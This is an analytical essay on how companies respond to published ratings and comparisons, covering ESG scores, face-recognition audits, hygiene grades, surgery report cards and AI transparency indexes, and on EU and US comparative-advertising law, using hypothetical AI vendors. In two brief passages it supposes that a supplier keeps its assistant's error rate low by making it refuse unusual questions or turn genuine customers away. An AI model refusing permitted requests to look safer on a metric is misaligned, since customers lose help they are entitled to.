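
Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, measured how companies react when a rater changes what it rewards. They used the monthly marks that the ESG agency Sustainalytics gave 300 companies between August 2009 and September 2019. Sustainalytics marked each company from 0 to 100 on dozens of criteria and combined the marks using weights that it changed from time to time. If companies care about their ratings, their marks on a criterion should improve after its weight goes up, though probably with a delay, since changes such as cleaning up a factory take time.

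When Sustainalytics raised the weight of a criterion, companies' marks on it rose in the same month. An extra percentage point of weight was associated with 0.9 more points on that criterion, about 14% of a typical change in a mark. This estimate allows for each company's usual performance on the criterion, its general improvement over time, and trends that affected every company. When Sustainalytics lowered a weight, marks didn't fall.

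To test whether companies had actually changed, Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared the part of the marks that moved with the weights with two outside records. It didn't predict fewer damaging incidents in the press over the following year. It was also almost unrelated to the toxic chemicals that companies reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency over the next two years, except for small reductions in the amounts treated or transferred off site.

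The effect was strongest for criteria meant to measure preparedness. A company can meet many of these by writing a policy, for example on money laundering or human rights. Before Sustainalytics publishes a rating, it shows the company a draft and asks for comments, which gives the company a chance to send in such a policy.

Sustainalytics may have changed how it marked a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight. Marks did become more volatile in those months, as this would suggest, but a new method should lower marks about as often as it raises them, and they mostly rose. Cornaggia and Cornaggia also checked whether the agency was choosing criteria to make companies look better. The criteria it dropped had an average mark of 61.5 and the ones it added averaged 47.6, the opposite of what we would expect if it were trying to raise scores.

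Cornaggia and Cornaggia call the improvements cosmetic. They have good evidence that conduct didn't suddenly change, but it can't distinguish an empty policy from a real practice that the company had never mentioned, because announcing either one would not reduce pollution or scandals.

A company's rating can also rise when the company does nothing. Cornaggia and Cornaggia cite *Bloomberg Businessweek*, which reviewed 155 upgrades by the agency MSCI and concluded that as many as half of the companies had gained only from changes in the agency's method. If Birch revises its table and Alder's position improves, the bank should check whether Birch changed the rows.

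### Companies that fixed the product

A policy document does little to help a company whose product fails a public test. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later and added Amazon and Kairos.

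The three companies Buolamwini and Gebru named had narrowed the gap considerably. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Megvii, and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which they had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%, much like those of the other three a year before. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, their rates should have fallen too.

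Five companies are a small sample, and the second test used the same photographs, so the named companies could have tuned their software to pictures of that kind. The testers were also academics, and a company may accept bad news more readily from a university than from a competitor. Still, the companies had to change their software to lower the error rate, and each could check for itself whether its repairs had worked. The same would be true if Birch tested Alder's assistant and published the test in full.

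### Restaurant grades

The best-known evidence that published grades change how businesses behave comes from restaurants. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their hygiene inspections in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, though some cities adopted it later.

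Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Because inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, which fell by 20% compared with the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive disorders. They concluded that restaurants had become cleaner, and that diners switching to better restaurants couldn't explain the whole fall.

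In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found a different explanation for the fall in admissions. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California in the years before the cards, and admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, where grading hadn't changed, they found almost the same apparent effect.

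In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. But they reported that the fall was pronounced only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant when compared with the rest of Southern California. The cards may still have prevented some illness. In a working-paper version of their critique, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note that better study designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

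Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But the hospital figures were the main reason to believe that the higher scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors, so the evidence that kitchens became cleaner is now much weaker than its fame suggests. The revenue finding matters more for comparisons published by competitors, because it suggests that customers use a simple grade when they see it while choosing.

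*Digitizing Disclosure*, a 2018 conference paper on San Francisco, found the same when the review site Yelp displayed hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. A special alert for the worst restaurants cut them by another 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. The restaurants couldn't control whether Yelp showed the alert, just as Alder can't control Birch's table. Unlike Birch, though, Yelp doesn't compete with the businesses it rates.

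### Better figures, worse care

Grades based on outcomes can also do harm, even when they appear to work. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that New York's bypass death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, had fallen by 41% in three years.

Dranove and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly Americans with heart disease in the two states and elsewhere, before and after the report cards, whether or not they had surgery. Sick patients became more likely to go to a hospital suited to them, but doctors and hospitals also shifted surgery towards healthier patients. On balance, at least in the short run, care cost more and patients' health got worse, especially among the very ill.

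A hospital's published death rate can improve while more people die. Suppose a hospital operates on 80 moderately ill patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 severely ill ones, of whom 10% die. On average, 2.8 of the 100 patients die, so it publishes a death rate of 2.8%. If it turns the severely ill away, its published rate falls to 1%. But if 20% of the severely ill die without surgery, an average of 4.8 of the original 100 patients now die. New York's adjustment for illness was meant to prevent this, but a surgeon can often see more about a patient than the adjustment takes into account.

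A supplier can also keep an AI assistant's error rate low by making it refuse unusual questions, but then customers of a bank that uses the assistant get no help with complicated problems.

In 2002 the US government began to publish measures of each nursing home's quality, such as the share of residents with pressure sores. Susan Feng Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that quality improved on the published measures and deteriorated on others. A home has a limited number of nurses, and the published measures gave it a reason to shift their time to the care being measured. An AI supplier's safety team is limited too. If every comparison tests whether an assistant resists trickery and none tests whether it leaks addresses, the team will probably work on resisting trickery.

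### Three years of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest record of how AI companies respond to repeated grading comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly by researchers at Stanford. They score AI developers out of 100, with one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the wages of the people who prepare its training data. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that one aim was to encourage developers to share more. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the project, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped comparisons with competitors would motivate companies to improve.

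| Edition | Companies scored | Who gathered the evidence | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 of 19 contacted | The companies | The same 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 of 23 contacted | 7 companies; the researchers for the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 40.7 |

Scores rose in 2024 mostly because companies published facts they already knew. When asked to write their own reports, they disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed how much computing power they had used, and several said they employed nobody to create training data. This is a success for a transparency index, but it doesn't show that any company's risk management improved. It is also uncertain how much of the change the index caused. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies seldom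 explain why they change their disclosures and usually have several reasons.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the sharp fall in 2025 as a reversal of earlier progress, but both the method and the companies changed that year. The seven companies that kept cooperating and wrote their own reports averaged about 54, close to their 2024 average of 56, although many of the indicators had become stricter. The six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged about 25.

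The average held steady, but some companies' scores rose or fell sharply. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. Some companies clearly disclosed less than before on the same subject. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret, because the researchers graded an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, and Mistral didn't write a report the second time.

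Other companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part in the index in 2025. One company told the researchers that this sort of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

The five Frontier Model Forum members that the researchers scored all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a comparison stops influencing a company once the company is no longer near the bottom.

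The index led some companies to disclose more about how they protect their models from theft. Wang and colleagues had found that 11 of 16 companies disclosed nothing on the subject. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 met an indicator on it, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures. The two lists of companies differ, but the change supports the suspicion that many of the earlier zero scores reflected practices that companies had but did not publish.

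### When a competitor's weakness becomes an excuse

Comparison can also give a company a reason to do less. Stelling and colleagues found several safety frameworks that measure risk against competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model "would uniquely enable" an attack. Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk from its own model would then be small. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company consider how little risk a model adds to what competitors already offer. OpenAI reserved a similar right in April 2025, but said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

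The reasoning behind these clauses is partly sound. Someone who wants help with a chemical attack will use whichever model gives it most easily. If Alder's model helps anyone who asks, strong safeguards on Birch's model stop few attackers, and Birch may lose customers because of them. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when others proceed with weaker safeguards.

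If every developer can relax its safeguards to match a weaker competitor's, safeguards can decline across the industry. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 9, 8 and 5 out of 10, and the stronger two are allowed to match the weakest. All three end up at 5, and if one then drops to 4, the others may follow. Each can truthfully say that it added little to the existing risk. If the stronger two had to stay at least a point above the weakest, as OpenAI's wording roughly implies, they would stop at 6, but they would still fall whenever the weakest did.

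A supplier can't excuse harm to its own customers by pointing out that other suppliers do the same. If Birch leaks the bank's records, the leak harms the bank just as much when Alder leaks records too. So the bank can reasonably ask that no promise to protect its data depend on what other suppliers do.

A competitor's comparison can help a company invoke these clauses, which require evidence that others lag behind. Birch could use Alder's red cross to win customers and later to justify weakening its own safeguards. Absence-of-evidence scoring makes this worse, because if the cross means only that Alder published nothing, Birch would be lowering its standard to match a weakness that may not exist.

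When a company loosens a commitment, an explanation helps outsiders judge whether it learned something or was lowering its standards because others had. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind and xAI weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally.

The same comparisons can also raise standards. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company whose framework matched the best mark on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Many of the missing commitments must be possible, since a competitor has already made them. The bank could ask Alder, for instance, why it doesn't commit to a yearly outside audit when G42 does. But the company with the best wording may not have the best practice. Stelling and colleagues note that companies with less advanced models may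 find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

### When fixing pays better than faking

Alder's choice after a bad mark depends on what each response costs and what it earns. Suppose a better mark is worth G to Alder in extra contracts. Building real defences costs F and earns the better mark with probability r. An empty page costs K and earns the mark with probability q, but with probability p somebody exposes it, and Alder then loses L. The expected gains are:

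- fixing: r × G − F
- an empty page: q × G − K − p × L
- doing nothing: 0

Let G be €200,000, F €120,000, K €5,000 and L €300,000.

| Birch's comparison | Gain from fixing | Gain from an empty page | Alder's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch reads documents and nobody checks them (r = 1, q = 1, p = 0) | €80,000 | €195,000 | Empty page |
| Birch reads documents, but somebody exposes half of the empty pages (r = 1, q = 1, p = 0.5) | €80,000 | €45,000 | Fix |
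| Birch tests the assistant, and an empty page earns the mark one time in ten (r = 1, q = 0.1, p = 0) | €80,000 | €15,000 | Fix |
| Birch never updates its table (r = 0, q = 0, p = 0) | −€120,000 | −€5,000 | Do nothing |

So Alder is more likely to change its practice if the comparison measures what Alder's product does, faking costs more than it earns, Alder can get the mark corrected afterwards, and its customers care. If the better mark were worth only €100,000, fixing the practice would lose money in every row.

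How companies respond seems to depend on what a rating measures. Sustainalytics rewarded policies that a company could write quickly, and scores rose within a month. Tests of face recognition measured the software itself, and companies improved it. But when states measured the outcomes of bypass surgery, hospitals chose healthier patients, which was easier than improving the surgery. Alder could take a similar shortcut by having its assistant turn more people away. Birch can prevent this by counting the genuine customers the assistant turns away as well as the tricksters it lets through.

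A right of reply can help inform buyers or distort their choices. Sustainalytics heard from companies in private before it published, which probably helped them raise their marks without changing anything. The 2025 transparency index also sent companies their initial scores and invited objections. Companies corrected or updated their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and scores rose by almost 10 points. But the index then published each company's report, so anyone can check what the company claimed. If Birch invites Alder to answer, it should print the answer beside the mark.

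Two of these probabilities are different for a competitor than for an ESG agency. Birch has good reason to expose an empty page on Alder's website, which raises p. But it has little reason to rerun its test once Alder has fixed the fault. This lowers r, so Alder may decide the repair isn't worth making. The bank can raise r by asking Alder to repeat Birch's test on the current version and send the results.

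## What advertising law allows a competitor to say

Alder could also sue Birch over its table. A European court can order Birch to prove its claims, while an American court usually expects Alder to prove them false. Neither court protects false statements of fact, but both leave Birch considerable freedom to choose which true facts to print.

### The European conditions

The EU's rules are in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006). Advertising there means any representation a business makes to promote its goods or services, so a web page, a sales slide and a blog post can all qualify. An advertisement is comparative if it identifies a competitor, even by implication. Article 4 permits a comparison only if it meets all of eight conditions. Four of them matter most for a safety table:

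- It must not mislead.
- It must compare goods or services that meet the same needs.
- It must objectively compare one or more "material, relevant, verifiable and representative" features.
- It must not discredit or denigrate a competitor's brand, products, services or activities.

The rest deal with matters such as imitation products and protected regional names.

For much of the twentieth century, German and Austrian courts banned nearly all comparisons, including true ones. Augenhofer's *Comparative Advertising in Europe* lists the courts' reasons: a company would show only its own good points, nobody judges their own interests objectively, and a competitor shouldn't have to let others profit from its weaknesses. The first two resemble the worries a bank should have about Birch's table. Augenhofer replies that the first reason applies to every advertisement.

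In 1997 the EU allowed comparative advertising in all its member states, on the grounds that it informs buyers and stimulates competition. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, therefore reads the conditions that comparisons must meet in the way most favourable to comparison. Hoes (2003) reports in *Court of Justice of the European Communities* that the court has also barred member states from adding stricter rules on a comparison's form or content.

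### Spectacles, hypermarkets and what misleads

That ruling came from a case about spectacles. In September 1997 the Austrian chain Hartlauer sent out about two million leaflets attacking opticians' prices. One comparison was between a €423 pair from Pippig, an optician in Linz, and a €146 pair from Hartlauer. The frames were the same, but Pippig's pair had lenses by Zeiss, a famous maker, and Hartlauer's had lenses by Optimed, which few customers knew. The leaflet named both lens makers, but the radio and television advertisements did not mention that the lenses differed.

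The CJEU ruled in 2003 that leaving a brand name out of a comparison can mislead if the brand matters to buyers and one of the two brands is much better known. Augenhofer reports that the Austrian Supreme Court then found the advertising in that case misleading. Birch would run a similar risk if it compared its best model with "Alder's assistant" without saying that it had tested Alder's cheapest plan.

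The CJEU rejected Pippig's other arguments. It allowed Hartlauer to buy the test pair before stocking that frame itself, and to pick comparisons in which the price gap was larger than average. It also held that naming Pippig and showing its logo and shop front did not denigrate Pippig, as long as the comparison met the other conditions. By the same reasoning, Birch may compare the subjects on which it does best.

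A supermarket case limits what competitors may say in comparative advertising. In December 2012 the French chain Carrefour began a television campaign comparing its prices for 500 branded products with those of competitors, including Intermarché. From the second advertisement on, it compared prices from its own hypermarkets with prices from Intermarché's smaller supermarkets, although both chains had shops of various sizes. Carrefour indicated this only with the word "Super" in small letters under Intermarché's name and in small print on its website.

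In *Carrefour Hypermarchés SAS v ITM Alimentaire International SASU* (2017), the CJEU reasoned that because prices tend to vary with shop size, comparing one chain's larger shops with another's smaller ones can create or enlarge a price difference. The court didn't ban such comparisons, but it found this one liable to mislead because viewers would assume that it covered all the shops in both chains. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's summary, *Comparative advertising based on prices between shops of different formats and sizes*, the advertisement itself must clearly state the difference in shop size. A Paris court had already ordered Carrefour to pay Intermarché's parent company €800,000 of the €3 million it had asked for, and Carrefour had appealed.

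The same reasoning that applies to the size of a shop applies to an AI model's settings. If Birch tests its own assistant with reasoning switched on and Alder's with it switched off, Birch must say so in the table. A note elsewhere on its website probably wouldn't be enough.

A heading can also make a comparison misleading. An advertisement can mislead if customers wrongly believe that the selected goods represent the advertiser's prices in general, according to IPPT's *Lidl v Vierzon Distribution* (2010), a summary of another CJEU ruling. A table of calls is fine under the heading "How often each assistant gives in to tricky callers", but under "Which assistant is safer?" it suggests that Birch chose calls that fairly represent safety as a whole.

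### Who can check, and who must prove

The meaning of "verifiable" also comes from a dispute over grocery prices. In January 2004 the Belgian chain Colruyt wrote to its customers that a family spending €100 a week there had saved between €155 and €293 in 2003, compared with shopping at Aldi, Lidl or Makro. Colruyt based this on a price index that used 18,000 prices a day from other stores. Lidl objected that the letter listed neither the products nor their prices, and that it gave a single savings range for several competitors.

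In *Lidl Belgium GmbH & Co. KG v Etablissementen Franz Colruyt NV* (2006), the CJEU accepted that a letter can't list thousands of products. But Colruyt had to tell readers where and how they could easily examine the details, so that they could check the claim themselves or, if that took special skill, have someone else check it. The court also said that the requirement to compare "objectively" rules out comparisons based on the advertiser's subjective assessment. It added that an advertisement may mislead if it hides that it covers only a sample, or if it gives one range of savings for a group of competitors without showing where each one stands. A claim of "up to 40% fewer leaks than other leading assistants" would have both faults.

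In a factual dispute, Article 7 of the directive lets a court require the advertiser to produce its evidence, within a short time if the claim is a comparison. If the evidence is missing or inadequate, the court may treat the claim as inaccurate. The CJEU added in the Colruyt case that an advertiser must be able to prove its comparison quickly, but needn't give everyone the proof before the advertisement appears. Birch should therefore have its test records ready before it publishes.

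The directive also requires each country to give its courts or regulators the power to stop an unlawful comparison, if necessary before publication. Alder wouldn't have to show that it had lost money or that Birch had been careless.

### The American rule

Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, a federal law, makes a company liable for false or misleading statements of fact in its advertising, whether about its own products or another company's. The courts allow only businesses whose sales or reputation are likely to be harmed by the statements to sue. Alder could therefore sue Birch, but a bank that chose the wrong supplier because of Birch's table would have to sue under another law.

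If a statement is literally false, a court can ban it without asking how buyers understood it. If it is true but misleading, the challenger must show that it is likely to deceive customers, usually by paying for a survey. Some advertisements fall between the two. *BeebeTMLaw 5.0 False Advertising Chapter* (Beebe, 2019) describes a 2007 case in which DirecTV's commercial never explicitly said that its picture was better than cable's, but the court treated it as making that claim by necessary implication.

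The Act doesn't cover puffery, meaning boasts too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. The standard example is Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." In 2000 an appeals court held that the slogan was puffery on its own but became a factual claim when Papa John's ran it alongside advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. "A safer kind of AI" is probably puffery too, but it would probably become a factual claim if a vendor printed it above a table of test results.

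The most important case for AI testing is about motor oil. In 1991 Quaker State advertised that "tests prove" its oil protected engines better at start-up than any other leading oil of its grade. In tests with the engine at −20°F, Quaker State's oil reached the engine parts in 345 seconds, while four competing oils took between 430 and 510 seconds. But those tests didn't measure engine wear, and earlier tests that did had found no significant difference after 64 starts. Castrol's experts explained that oil left over from the previous drive protects the engine until the new oil arrives, so the faster flow gave no added protection.

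In *Castrol, Inc. v. Quaker State Corporation* (1992), the Second Circuit upheld an order barring a Quaker State commercial until trial and explained what a challenger must prove. If an advertisement merely claims that a product is superior, the challenger must prove that it isn't. If the advertisement claims that tests prove the product superior, the challenger need only show that the tests don't prove it, either because they are unreliable or because they measure something else.

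Many AI safety tests resemble the oil test, because they measure something convenient that is supposed to predict harm. Suppose Birch's assistant refuses more disguised requests for forbidden content than Alder's does. If Birch then advertised that "tests prove Birch protects your customers' data better", Alder could win by pointing out that the tests didn't measure data protection, without testing anything itself. Alder would have a much harder time attacking an accurate report that "in 1,000 calls on 3 March, Birch's assistant gave away an address 4 times and Alder's did so 11 times".

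Under this rule, a vendor with weak evidence may also do better not to mention it. If Birch writes "Birch is safer than Alder" without citing a test, and a court treats this as a statement of fact, Alder has to prove that its own assistant is at least as safe. There is no agreed way to measure that. Citing a test would make Alder's case easier.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, partly closes this gap. According to Practical Law's *Comparative Advertising Law in the US* (2010), the FTC considers whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable customer, whether it is likely to affect what they buy, and whether the advertiser has evidence for it. But Alder can't enforce that standard itself, and the FTC pursues only a small share of doubtful advertisements.

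The FTC otherwise favours comparisons. In a 1979 policy statement, it encouraged advertisers to name competitors and called truthful comparison an important source of information. It also allowed disparagement that was truthful and not deceptive, and told industry bodies not to demand more proof for comparative claims than for others. European courts have been stricter. Augenhofer describes an Austrian printer whose leaflet asked readers whether they had paid too much at their printing office in the past, and promised faster work. The leaflet named nobody, but the Austrian Supreme Court found it disparaging. Augenhofer thinks an American court would probably never object to such a leaflet.

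Many American companies avoid court and complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), a body that the advertising industry set up to police itself. The NAD expects the advertiser to support its claims, which is closer to Article 7 than to the Lanham Act. It can't enforce its decisions, but it can refer a company that ignores them to the FTC.

### Facts, opinions and research

American law protects opinions, so a case can depend on whether a label states a fact. Malwarebytes, whose security software warns users about dangerous programs, labelled the programs of its competitor Enigma "malicious", "threats" and "potentially unwanted programs". Tushnet (2023), in *The fact/opinion divide*, explains that a trial judge dismissed Enigma's case because he considered all of these labels opinions. An appeals court, with one judge dissenting, held that a security company makes a factual claim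 that can be proved wrong when it calls a competitor's software malicious or a threat, but that "potentially unwanted" is an opinion.

Malwarebytes then argued that a reasonable customer would know what the labels meant because it had published its definitions and criteria. The trial court rejected this argument, noting Enigma's allegation that hundreds of its users had complained (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*). A vendor therefore can't count on published definitions to protect a label, such as a red cross, that suggests something worse than its definition.

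Ratings on a scale get more legal protection than yes-or-no claims. NutriSearch publishes a guide that gives nutritional supplements up to five stars. One manufacturer, Ariix, alleged that its competitor Usana had secretly paid for first place. In *Ariix v. NutriSearch* (2021), the appeals court ruled that if this was true, the guide was commercial speech and Ariix could sue. The star ratings were still opinions, according to *When do sponsored product reviews become advertising*, an article by the law firm FKKS. But the judges treated the guide's claim to be independent as a statement of fact. They did the same with NutriSearch's refusal to give Ariix a certification that depended on specific yes-or-no criteria, according to Bona Law, the firm that represented Ariix.

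The case then depended on whether the guide was promoting the defendants' own goods, since its alleged aim was to sell Usana's. The trial court accepted that NutriSearch could count as Usana's agent (Tushnet, 2023, *agency liability theory satisfies commercial advertising or promotion requirement*). If Birch secretly paid for an "independent" AI ranking, the ranking's publisher could face the same argument.

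Scientific work gets the most protection. ONY and Chiesi sold competing treatments for premature babies' lungs. In 2011, researchers whom Chiesi had paid published a study in a peer-reviewed journal concluding that babies who received ONY's product were more likely to die. ONY sued Chiesi, its American distributor Cornerstone and the researchers, among others, alleging that the study left out data that would have explained the difference.

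In *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of ONY's false advertising suit over a scientific article. It held that scientific conclusions aren't grounds for such a claim if the data are genuine, the article describes the data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. The companies ONY sued could also quote the article in their marketing, because they reported its conclusions correctly. The judges preferred to leave the dispute to other scientists, who could publish a reply.

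### One line in a scorecard

Suppose Birch's table contains the line "Competitor X: no public evidence of incident response", and Competitor X is Alder. Incident response means how a company detects, contains and reports a security failure. Alder has a team for this and a written plan, but has published nothing about either.

Under the EU directive, the subject is clearly material to a bank, and the line is verifiable if Birch tells readers where it searched, when, and what it would have accepted as evidence. Birch's own column is the bigger risk. If Birch ticked its own box because its staff know there is a plan, one column reports what staff know and the other what is public, so the comparison is uneven, much like the one between Carrefour's hypermarkets and Intermarché's supermarkets. A court might also decide that buyers will read the line as a statement about what Alder does. In a dispute,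 Birch could have to produce a record of its search at short notice. It probably wouldn't have to prove that Alder has no plan, as long as its wording covers only what is public.

Under the Lanham Act the line is literally true if nothing is public, and a single overlooked page would make it false. It is less clear whether a document that only account holders can read, like OpenAI's SOC 2 report, counts as public. If the line is true, Alder would have to show that it misleads buyers, for instance by surveying purchasing managers. Small changes of wording would alter these answers:

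| What Birch prints about Alder | Under the EU directive | Under the Lanham Act |
|---|---|---|
| "We found no incident response plan on Alder's website on 3 March", with the same search applied to Birch | Probably lawful | True, and hard to call misleading |
| "No public evidence of incident response" | Depends on Birch's own column and on whether readers can check the search | True if nothing is public; Alder needs evidence that it misleads |
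| A red cross beside "Incident response" | Probably misleading | Probably false by necessary implication |
| "Alder doesn't take incidents seriously" | Probably unlawful, because nobody can verify it and it denigrates Alder | Probably an opinion, so lawful |

The systems differ most on the last line, which is also the least useful to the bank. American law gives the vaguest accusation the most protection. European law comes closer to what a buyer needs, though it might also punish a fair but blunt judgement.

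The directive less clearly covers an attack that makes no comparison. The definition in Article 2 requires only that an advertisement identify a competitor. But an advertisement that compares nothing can't meet conditions that require a comparison, so a strict reading would ban it. *Advertising, Comparative*, a 2012 entry in the legal encyclopedia Max-EuP, noted that the CJEU had not decided the point and that most German scholars thought Article 4 covered only advertisements that present competing products as alternatives.

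### A ranking of competitors' models

Now suppose Birch reports on its research blog that it made 1,000 tricky calls to each of five companies' assistants, and that its own came first.

Calling the post research doesn't exempt it from the EU directive if it promotes Birch's product. Birch would have to name the versions and settings it tested and let readers examine the details, which is a problem for testers that keep their questions secret, as Gray Swan does. In the Colruyt case, the CJEU accepted that a third party may check the details if readers lack the skill. Birch could perhaps give its questions to an auditor whom any reader could hire, but no court has decided whether that would be enough.

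It is also unclear whether a ranking is "objective". A count of leaked addresses is objective, but a total that combines leaks, refusals and honesty depends on the weights Birch chose, and a judge could call that a subjective assessment. A German case involving the insurer HUK-Coburg and a comparison website that grades insurance policies raised the question of whether grades can be objective, but the CJEU decided the case on another ground in 2025.

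In the United States, Birch would cite ONY. It has a fair argument, since AI researchers disagree about how to measure safety, and a post that accurately describes its data and methods meets much of the court's test. But the ONY article had been peer-reviewed in a journal, and the judges relied on that. No court has decided how far the protection extends to a company's own blog, and Anthropic's system cards would be a good test case.

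Birch's marketing team could easily lose the protection. If the post reports that Birch's model did best on 1,000 scripted calls and a banner then announces "Tests prove Birch is the safest assistant", Alder can challenge the banner as Castrol challenged the oil commercial, even if the post is entirely accurate.

There appears to be no published ruling by a court or the NAD on a safety comparison between AI developers. The closest decisions concern companies' claims about their own products. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general text at 53%. The same year the NAD reviewed Microsoft's claims about its Copilot assistant, which relied on a study in which most users felt more productive. The NAD concluded that this didn't support a claim of actual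 productivity. As in the Quaker State case, the evidence didn't establish what the advertising claimed.

AI competitors have also begun to make such accusations in court. In 2025 OpenEvidence and Doximity, which both offer AI tools that answer doctors' questions, sued each other, and the claims included false advertising. Courts may therefore answer some of the questions above soon, though companies usually settle.

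### Raters that the rules don't reach

The German insurance case also shows that the directive covers only comparisons made by competitors. Check24 scores insurance policies on criteria such as price and arranges contracts between customers and insurers. HUK-Coburg sued it, arguing that the scores weren't objective, as the directive requires. *Comparison websites outside scope of comparative advertising* (2025) explains that the CJEU asked whether customers could substitute one company's services for the other's. Check24 doesn't provide insurance, so, subject to the German court's confirmation, it isn't HUK-Coburg's competitor and its scores aren't comparative advertising. Laws against unfair practices towards consumers still apply to Check24.

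RPC's *CJEU rules on comparative advertising and online comparison services* (2025) gives the general rule that restrictions on comparative advertising apply only to businesses that offer the goods or services they compare. The CJEU's ruling doesn't bind British courts, though Bird & Bird's *Comparative advertising* notes that they may take it into account.

So the Future of Life Institute could give Alder an F under much looser rules than Birch could. This makes some sense, since Birch has more to gain from being unfair. Some raters fall between the two because they have a partial interest. IntuitionLabs is an Anthropic partner but doesn't make an assistant, so its comparison probably falls outside the directive unless IntuitionLabs acts on Anthropic's behalf. Gray Swan would be harder to place if its leaderboard promoted its own line of hardened models.

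The EU regulates one kind of independent rater, the ESG rating agency, quite strictly. Since 2 July 2026, Regulation 2024/3005 has required agencies that sell ESG ratings in the EU to get permission from the European Securities and Markets Authority or have their home country's rules recognised. They must publish an overview of their methods and data sources, explain how they estimate missing data and, if they combine environmental, social and governance marks into a single rating, disclose the weight of each. An agency can still treat a company's silence as LSEG does, but it must disclose that it does so.

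The regulation requires disclosure of conflicts of interest and generally bars the company that issues the ratings from selling consulting, credit ratings or audits, though another company in the same group may sell them. The regulator can fine an agency that breaks the rules, but it can't tell an agency what rating to give or which method to use.

None of this applies to AI safety scorecards. The regulation covers environmental, social and governance scores, and was written with investors in mind. An index that grades AI developers on governance uses some of the same vocabulary but isn't the kind of commercial rating the law was written for.

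The rules on conflicts couldn't simply be extended to competitors' comparisons either, because they bar a company from selling what it rates, so no company could publish a comparison that included its own product. The rules on method would be easier to apply. If Birch had to state its data sources, the date of its search and what a blank cell means, and to apply the same rule to its own column, the bank could find most of the tricks in a posture comparison by reading the notes. Meeting these requirements would add about a page of text.

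### What the threat of a lawsuit deters

A lawsuit can stop a false comparison, and the risk of being sued can make an honest comparison more believable, as the signalling models predict. But that risk can also discourage companies from publishing true findings.

Suppose Birch has a true finding that makes Alder look bad, and publishing it would bring €200,000 in extra business. There is a 20% chance that Alder sues, perhaps to scare Birch, and Birch would then spend €300,000 on a successful defence. The expected legal cost is €60,000, so Birch publishes, with an expected net gain of €140,000.

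A start-up with the same true finding might gain only €40,000 from publishing it. Its expected legal cost is still €60,000, so it does not publish, and the bank never learns of the fault. The legal threat that deters false claims has also deterred a true one. If Alder had to repay three quarters of the defence costs when it lost, the expected cost would fall to €15,000 and the start-up would publish.

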